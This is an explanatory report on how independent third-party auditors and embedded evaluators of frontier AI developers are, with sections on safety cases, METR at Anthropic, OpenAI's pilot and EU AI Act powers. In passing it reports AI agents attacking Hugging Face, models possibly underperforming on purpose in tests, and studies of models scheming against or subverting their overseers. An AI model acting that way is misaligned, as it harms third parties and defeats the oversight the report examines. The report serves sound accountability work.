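# Auditor independence and reporting lines in third-party audits of frontier AI developers

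## What is an audit of an AI safety case, and who controls the auditor?

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, a body outside the company checks the developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish claims about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how they decide whether a model is fit for release. Outsiders can check few of these claims from public information because the developers keep the evidence (test results, training records and unreleased models) private. An auditor sees some of that evidence under a duty of confidentiality and reports whether the claims hold.

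Most outside checks today are voluntary, and the developer negotiates the terms with the organization doing the checking. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to reduce the developer's control. The proposals differ on who chooses the auditor, who pays it, who receives its report and who can dismiss it.

### A safety case in miniature

Such an auditor would increasingly examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term similarly and adds that the argument must be defensible, which implies that somebody will challenge it.

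Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and claims that it cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses nearly the same claim as its sample in a report on third-party assessments.) The developer might argue that untrained people who attempt such a weapon fail at particular laboratory steps, so a model that doesn't help with those steps adds little to the danger, and that this model doesn't help with them. Biologists' opinions about which steps defeat novices support the first part of the argument. Test questions about exactly those steps support the second, because the model does no better on them than a novice with a search engine. The developer also relies on assumptions that it should write down: that the testers tried hard to get good answers, that the model was not underperforming on purpose, and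 that no customer will retrain it.

An auditor can check a safety case in three ways, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing, methodology review and holistic review. In replication testing, the auditor runs the tests again. In methodology review, it asks whether the tests measure the right thing, such as laboratory skill rather than only textbook microbiology. In holistic review, it asks whether the conclusion follows from the results. Even if every result is accurate, the conclusion may not follow, for example because the developer treated a failure to find danger as proof that there was none. The Forum acknowledges that holistic review relies on documents, which describe the system as its designers intended it and may not match the system in use.

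The safety case comes from British safety regulation. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and 1992 regulations made this a legal duty. The operator had to persuade an official that the installation was safe. AI researchers took up the method in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents the safety case as one way to do so.

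OpenAI adopted the idea for training in autumn 2026, after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines deal with the model's training, its containment in sealed-off computing environments and live monitoring of its actions. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

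*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

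So OpenAI has kept the document but left out the official, and everyone who holds a veto works for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi considered the guidelines a good list to aspire to and wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. But thezvi doubted that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. 卜 mentions the auditors' access but not who would choose them or where their findings would go.

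### What makes a check an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer a vocabulary for sorting outside checks. To evaluate, in their usage, is to measure or analyse the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. To verify is to confirm whether a specific claim is true, for example a figure for the computing power that went into training. Frontier AI auditing combines the two: outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". (They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.)

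Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that test AI models, so the definition partly describes what they want their own field to become. Little current work meets it. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside evaluators mostly measure models and seldom verify claims, partly because developers make few claims specific enough to verify.

A model evaluation can be one part of an audit. It produces a finding about the model's behaviour, such as how often it gives usable answers to dangerous questions. An auditor would also examine whether the developer drew the right conclusion from that finding and whether it followed its own procedures afterwards.

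Certification is a formal statement that a product, a person or an organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. Ordinary information security has several such standards, and some leading AI developers already hire auditors to check their compliance with one. An audit may end in a certificate or in a reasoned opinion with reservations.

A government inspection rests on legal powers. Inspectors can typically demand entry and documents, and a company that refuses faces a penalty. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But developers take part in this testing voluntarily, so it is evaluation by a government body rather than inspection.

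A third-party compliance review is narrower than an audit of a safety case. An independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework, the document in which it commits itself to tests and precautions. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2025, lists better compliance and more assurance for outsiders as likely benefits, and security risks, added cost and possible damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks. It discusses six design questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer considers, how it assesses compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings guide decisions and when reviews take place. The six do not include who pays the reviewer or who can drop it. A developer with a weak framework could pass such a review, because the reviewer checks the company's conduct against its own promises,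 while an auditor of a safety case has to judge whether the system is acceptably safe.

### Independence and competence

An auditor is independent in fact if it bases its judgement only on the evidence, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider would see no reason to doubt that. An auditor can have one kind of independence without the other. If an auditor owns shares in the developer, it may report honestly, but few people will believe the report. An auditor with no visible ties to the developer may privately hope for a job there.

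Rules can mostly govern only whether an auditor appears independent, because nobody can inspect a state of mind. Such rules still help protect actual independence, since visible ties are also the ones most likely to bias an auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes to guard against "either the appearance or the reality of conflict".

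An auditor also needs competence, the ability to find a flaw if there is one. A scrupulous auditor who cannot tell a good biological test from a bad one will pass the chatbot above in good faith. In AI, competence and independence are hard to find together because many of the people who know the systems best hold equity in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues accept a compromise in which lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while other team members must disclose what they hold.

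### Six powers over an auditor

"Control" of an auditor is too coarse a word for comparing arrangements. It covers at least six powers, which different parties can hold:

1. To select the auditor. A developer that chooses can shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues note that this freedom has caused recurring problems in other industries.
2. To pay it. A fee that depends on the verdict is the crude case. A flat fee also matters when one client supplies much of an auditor's income. Other fields often put the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, and there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor might find it hard to stay below that.
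3. To set its scope and access, meaning the claims it examines and the models, records and employees it gets to see. A truthful report on a narrow question can leave the dangerous question unasked.
4. To receive its findings first. The first reader gains time to fix the flaw, dispute the finding or prepare a public answer.
5. To permit publication. Evaluators now generally work under negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and sometimes the public does not even learn who they were.
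6. To renew or dismiss it. For an AI evaluator, renewal brings access to the next model as well as the next fee, so even a non-profit that takes no money from developers has something to lose.

Developer pressure is anything a developer does, or could do, that makes an auditor worse off for reporting an unfavourable finding. The definition includes what a developer could do because a developer with the power to end the relationship may never need to mention it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might jeopardise their access.

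The reporting line describes to whom the auditor owes its findings and who can act on them. The first depends on who receives the findings and who controls publication. The second depends on what the recipient can do, such as halt a release, order a repair, fine the company or protect the auditor from dismissal. A regulator that receives the report but has none of these powers can read the findings but not act on them. The reporting line is separate from selection and payment, so a developer can hire and pay an auditor whose findings go, by law, to somebody else. Much of the disagreement over audit design is about whether that is enough.

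### Three models and the voluntary baseline

Under today's voluntary arrangements, a developer invites an evaluator and the two negotiate a contract. Developers and philanthropies provide the funding. If the relationship deteriorates, no outside authority supports the evaluator.

A government-appointed auditor is either an auditor that a public body chooses or a public body that audits with its own staff. The developer may still pay through a levy, but it has no say in who receives the money.

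The developer hires and pays a regulator-accountable auditor, but the auditor also owes legal duties to a regulator. These include a duty to disclose serious findings, so the developer cannot keep them to itself.

Under accreditation, the developer still chooses its auditor, but only from a list of bodies whose competence and impartiality an authority has certified. The authority decides who joins the list and can remove an auditor from it, but does not have to see the findings of any particular audit.

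| Power | Voluntary baseline | Government-appointed auditor | Regulator-accountable auditor | Accredited auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Developer | Public body | Developer, perhaps with the regulator's approval | Developer, from an approved list |
| Pay | Developer or philanthropy | Public funds or a levy on developers | Developer | Developer |
| Set scope and access | Contract between developer and evaluator | Public body, within its legal powers | Law or regulator sets a minimum | Accreditation standard sets a minimum |
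| Receive findings first | Usually the developer | Public body | Developer, with a duty on the auditor to tell the regulator of serious findings | Developer |
| Permit publication | Developer, largely through the contract | Public body | Law or regulator | Developer, unless the scheme requires publication |
| Renew or dismiss | Developer | Public body | Developer, perhaps with notice to the regulator | Developer; the authority can withdraw accreditation |

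Real schemes mix the pure types shown in the columns. Companies listed on American stock exchanges hire and pay their own financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, oversees those auditors. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, with an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. They leave open who would pay, listing insurers, funds run by a regulator and industry levies as options. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is another hybrid, because companies sign it voluntarily but must then undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors.

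### Why a safety case leaves more room for pressure than a set of accounts

Auditors of safety cases have much less to guide their judgement than financial auditors do. Financial auditors also make judgement calls, such as what a doubtful loan is worth, but they have detailed accounting standards, bank statements to compare with the ledger, and a developed notion of how large an error must be to matter. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and no consensus on how much a system must change before an earlier verdict should be reopened. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare without technical standards, and that a holistic review varies with the reviewer's expertise. In a statement that appears in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it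 won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI likewise acknowledged that no standards yet exist for evaluations by embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the developer.

The wording of the claims adds to the difficulty. In the example above, the auditor's conclusion depends on what counts as "meaningful" help. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a real claim that Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI, which is that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" (red teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour). Assessing that claim requires someone to decide what counts as "strong".

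Pressure can influence which answer an auditor chooses within this range of defensible answers. If a rule fixes the answer, an auditor who gives way must write something false, which a later reader can catch. If the answer rests on judgement, the auditor can give way by choosing "limited support" over "inadequate support", perhaps without noticing. The mistake is also unlikely to be discovered. False financial accounts tend to be exposed when the company runs out of cash, but a safety case about a rare catastrophe can be badly wrong for years without the catastrophe occurring.

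The same uncertainty makes honest disagreement common, which makes it harder to police pressure on auditors. A developer's engineers often know the system better than the auditor does, and when they object to a draft they may be right. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the auditor corrected an error or gave in to the developer unless someone other than the developer has the first draft.

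Settled standards would narrow the range. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. However, auditors might then use that body's standards to judge its founders' own safety cases.

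## How independent are the evaluators of frontier AI today?

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and both published some of the terms. Until then evaluators had mostly tested models from outside, often shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Outside teams use their own methods to test a particular capability. For GPT-5, they tested, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. An evaluator who tests a model this way learns how it behaves, but learns little about how the developer trained it or what the developer's own monitors caught. An evaluator embedded in the company can ask about both.

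The new arrangements began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models improve and promised embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence".

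On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that an evaluator's staff might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the talks covered having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

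Neither company flatly denied the story. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But redaction alone can seriously weaken a report, because the facts a developer regards as trade secrets are sometimes relevant to a model's risk.

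### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was hosting six employees of the non-profit METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

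Anthropic's independent evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about architectural details leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when a question really depends on them.

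Anthropic has largely given up one of the six powers over an auditor, the power to permit publication. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks Anthropic had good reason for them, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

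Anthropic keeps much of the control over its arrangement with METR. It chose METR and decided what METR may not see. It must read a report before publication to redact it, so it learns of bad news before the public does. Because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can let it lapse.

Anthropic says that an evaluator of frontier models should hold no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An outsider could check the financial requirement against accounting records. The operational requirement is hard to reconcile with METR's arrangement, because its team works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices and would lose most of its evidence as soon as Anthropic closed the team's user accounts.

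The six-person embedded team also works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. This protects trade secrets, but it also keeps an embedded evaluator who doubts a finding from consulting the colleague who knows most about the subject.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR has similar access but a quite different reporting line. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR reports to Anthropic and the public. If METR finds something alarming, it can publish the finding but has to rely on others to act.

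Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has opened talks with Hugging Face.

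Anthropic justifies its approval rule for new evaluators by saying that they first have to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. This is reasonable, because an evaluator that misreads an unfamiliar system can confidently publish a mistake, and corrections seldom reach as many people. But the tiers also let Anthropic decide who may publish freely. It has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has to write an honest review of the company that will decide, partly based on that review, whether to move it up a tier. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its review. Anthropic could avoid this conflict of interest by fixing the conditions for promotion in advance or letting someone else apply them.

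### How METR deals with evidence it cannot print

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and those reviews show how an evaluator can write about evidence its readers cannot see. For its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR received non-public evidence from existing internal documents (some unredacted), written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that drew on this material.

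The marking helps readers judge how far to trust each conclusion. Others can check a conclusion that rests on METR's own published measurements, while one that rests on an interview is only as reliable as METR's judgement of the person it interviewed. The documents fall somewhere between the two. They may well have been written without an outside reviewer in mind, and so with less reason to tidy them up, but Anthropic chose which ones to share.

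The terms were different for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several participants. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while it works towards an answer), and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and wrote the public version only after the participants had approved which non-public information it could disclose. Each participant could therefore read its own assessment before the public version was written and keep non-public evidence out of it, even if METR disagreed with the reason.

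On 5 November 2026, METR released a heavily redacted report concluding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited the study and supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. The work started well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but conceded that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

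McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. The second reason is a serious one, and an evaluator that cares about safety may well accept it. But a developer can use it to withhold almost any detail of how its models improve, and readers cannot tell whether a redacted detail is dangerous or just embarrassing, so they have to rely on METR's opinion of the redactions.

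The November report is only limited evidence that an evaluator can publish bad news about its host. Its finding that AI development is speeding up was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing for a stock market listing while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. But the finding also supported the case that Amodei had been making in public, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Evaluators will face more pressure when they reach a conclusion that the company believes is wrong or that would stop a release.

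### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who oversee them, is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to take part for six weeks. METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to assess the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs and correct faults in them.

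OpenAI chose all four evaluators and negotiated separate terms with each. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are public in enough detail to compare with METR's terms with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
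| Grounds for withholding | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security risk, intellectual property | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
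| What the evaluator may say about its limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions and other limits affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any developer that gives outsiders access to its unreleased models needs some screening of that kind. The risk is that OpenAI could interpret "conflict of interest" too broadly, since a company could be tempted to see one in a researcher who had criticised it.

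Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and may request redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one of them. The second restriction is more troubling because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which gives the public good reason to want to know how models behave before release.

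Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep a finding entirely to themselves. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This gives Transluce a reporting line past the people whose work it is checking, which most evaluators have not had, but the line still ends inside OpenAI's own structure.

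An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo can search the logs for the gap. If it finds nothing conclusive, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

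This is reasonable, because engineers misremember things and a published rumour is hard to retract. But logs don't record every relevant fact. If a manager had told a team to stop asking about a strange result, that might be publishable only if OpenAI attested to it, and OpenAI would then be confirming its own misconduct.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data or redact Apollo's reports merely because the content might be unfavourable. It also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. This right cannot supply missing evidence, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow study as a general finding of safety.

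OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also provide for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods (during which a person may not move between evaluator and developer) and a period of responsible disclosure before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors had already included time to fix findings before they became public. Such a delay is ordinary practice in computer security, where publishing a flaw early helps attackers. It serves less purpose for a finding about bad management, which nobody can exploit in the same way.

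Goodfire's role is different enough that "evaluator" may be the wrong word. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some wish to stay independent, but few auditors could work comfortably for a client that had recently thought of buying them.

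### What the critics say, and what OpenAI answers

Most critics measured the pilot against Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most employees with a complaint about the company from continuing.

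Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could decide much of what the evaluators investigated and set different terms for each. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) The first objection is stronger than the second, because evaluators with different tasks need different access, and varying terms become suspicious only if the most critical evaluator gets the worst ones. Mother Jones also compared the pilot with METR's October proposal, in which METR said that evaluators would ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the proposal.

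thezvi was more generous. He considered all four evaluators good choices and gave OpenAI credit for starting a programme that nobody had forced on it. He was just as clear that it did not meet Altman's commitment, and he noticed that OpenAI's announcement left the September pledge unmentioned. Transluce agrees on the main fact, since it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI responded in part that this is a first phase. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and had a process for obtaining official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, argued that the company was giving access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. An evaluator testing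 one claim may not need everything an employee can see, but it often finds out what it needs only after looking around, and under these terms OpenAI decides how much it may see.

That difficulty became a public dispute in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised and had interpreted the entire scope as part of training a single model. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

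Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither side publicly identified a specific request OpenAI had refused, and that OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

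Without such a request, it is hard to say which of the two accounts is right. They may even be compatible, because one large training run contains a lot of material but is only part of one model's training. But Apollo set out to assess both whether models subvert control during internal use and whether training rewards it, and the training run alone is not enough to assess the first.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

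Outsiders had already carried out an earlier investigation at OpenAI at short notice. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit looked into what had happened. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them API credits to use its models. They initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reports.

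Three people could not read all the material in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that such agents have much worse judgement and are much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Mother Jones cites these admissions as evidence that the study was incomplete. It was, but the admissions also count in the investigators' favour, since people trying to please OpenAI would have had little reason to disclose the weaknesses in their own work.

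They also published facts that reflected badly on OpenAI. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in the attack. This is an encouraging sign of independence, but it was not a very hard test. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before the investigation, so OpenAI could no longer have kept it quiet and stood to benefit from a credible outside account.

The time limit is more worrying than the credits. API credits are worth little to an investigator who doesn't otherwise use them, whereas three people with two days on site can only follow the leads that turn up first. The investigators also needed a new invitation for each return visit, so those who wanted to come back had a reason to stay on good terms with their host. A body with a legal right to enter would not have had that incentive. No one has alleged that it changed what the investigators wrote.

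### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents its pilot as supporting its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi finds the link plausible, but suspects that OpenAI cites the accord because the accord commits it to less than Altman had promised.

President Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the signatories. The accord's layers of oversight include each company's internal controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

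By having auditors report to a board committee, the accord protects them somewhat from a manager who wants to bury a finding, but hardly at all if the company wants to bury it. Directors can dismiss a chief executive or block a release, so the committee has more power over a developer than any evaluator does. It is also one step removed from the engineers and managers whose work the auditor criticises. But directors answer to the company, and a damaging report could hurt a stock market listing that they are preparing. If they read a bad report and decide to take the risk anyway, they do not have to tell anyone outside the company.

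Google, Meta and xAI signed the same promise as Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI then offered their evaluators very different terms, so signing it does not determine who will audit the other signatories, what those auditors may see, or whether the public will read the results.

### Documented pressure and possible pressure

The events of 2026 contain a little documented developer pressure and a lot of the kind that the terms merely make possible.

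The best-documented conflicts concern access and publication. Named people at Apollo and OpenAI disagreed on the record about scope. Anthropic admitted that it had redacted much of METR's November report. The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought editorial control comes from unnamed sources. It is supported by a contract, seen by Reuters, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a developer got an evaluator to change a conclusion.

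OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 is harder to classify. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but this is an allegation by people with a grievance and does not establish why the company acted. An employer may have grounds unrelated to evaluators, or may object to how somebody shared information rather than with whom. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the employees passed on, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before.

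Even so, the allegation matters for the evaluators, because colleagues who believe it will be more careful about what they tell Apollo or METR, whether or not it is true. The evaluators lose neither money nor access, so this isn't pressure on them in the strict sense, but they get less information from employees. A rule that evaluators must report approaches from unapproved employees makes the problem worse. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted the promise of privacy.

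Most of the possible pressure comes from the prospect of further work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating the next assessment while it finishes its report on the pilot. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights, and SecureBio is waiting to hear about its tier. Each evaluator has something to gain from the goodwill of OpenAI or Anthropic while it is judging that company.

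The lack of evidence that any evaluator has yielded to pressure is only mildly reassuring. An evaluator that softened its wording would be unlikely to announce it, and confidentiality would hide many of the traces. Evaluators do have reasons to resist pressure, above all their reputations, which are most of what a small research organization can offer the public. Meinke's complaint also shows that an evaluator will publicly criticise its host during a pilot, but he was complaining about access, before Apollo had reached any finding.

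Control over access may be more useful to a developer than control over conclusions. A developer that pressures an evaluator to change "unsafe" to "safe" risks a scandal if the evaluator discloses it. Narrowing the scope of the evaluation is less risky because the developer can defend each restriction on grounds of security or trade secrets. If Nightingale's prediction about Apollo comes true, OpenAI will get some embarrassing press coverage, but the public still won't know whether the company's models work against their overseers.

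## How would auditors appointed by government work?

A government can take the choice of auditor away from the developer by giving a regulator legal powers to evaluate models, setting up a public institute that tests them with the developer's consent, or assigning a private auditor and charging the developer for the work. The European Union has recently acquired such legal powers, while Britain and the United States run institutes that rely on consent. Assigned auditors are better known in financial auditing, where South Korea assigns them to some listed companies for part of the time.

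### How the European Commission can evaluate a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Providers, the companies that supply these models, must document them. If a model is capable enough to carry "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

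An investigation normally starts with a request for documents. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask for the documents that a provider already has to draw up, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Commission must warn in each request of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

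The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this either to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents were not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU as a whole. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Investigating a systemic risk does not require the documents to have been insufficient, so the AI Office could go straight to testing a model that it considers dangerous.

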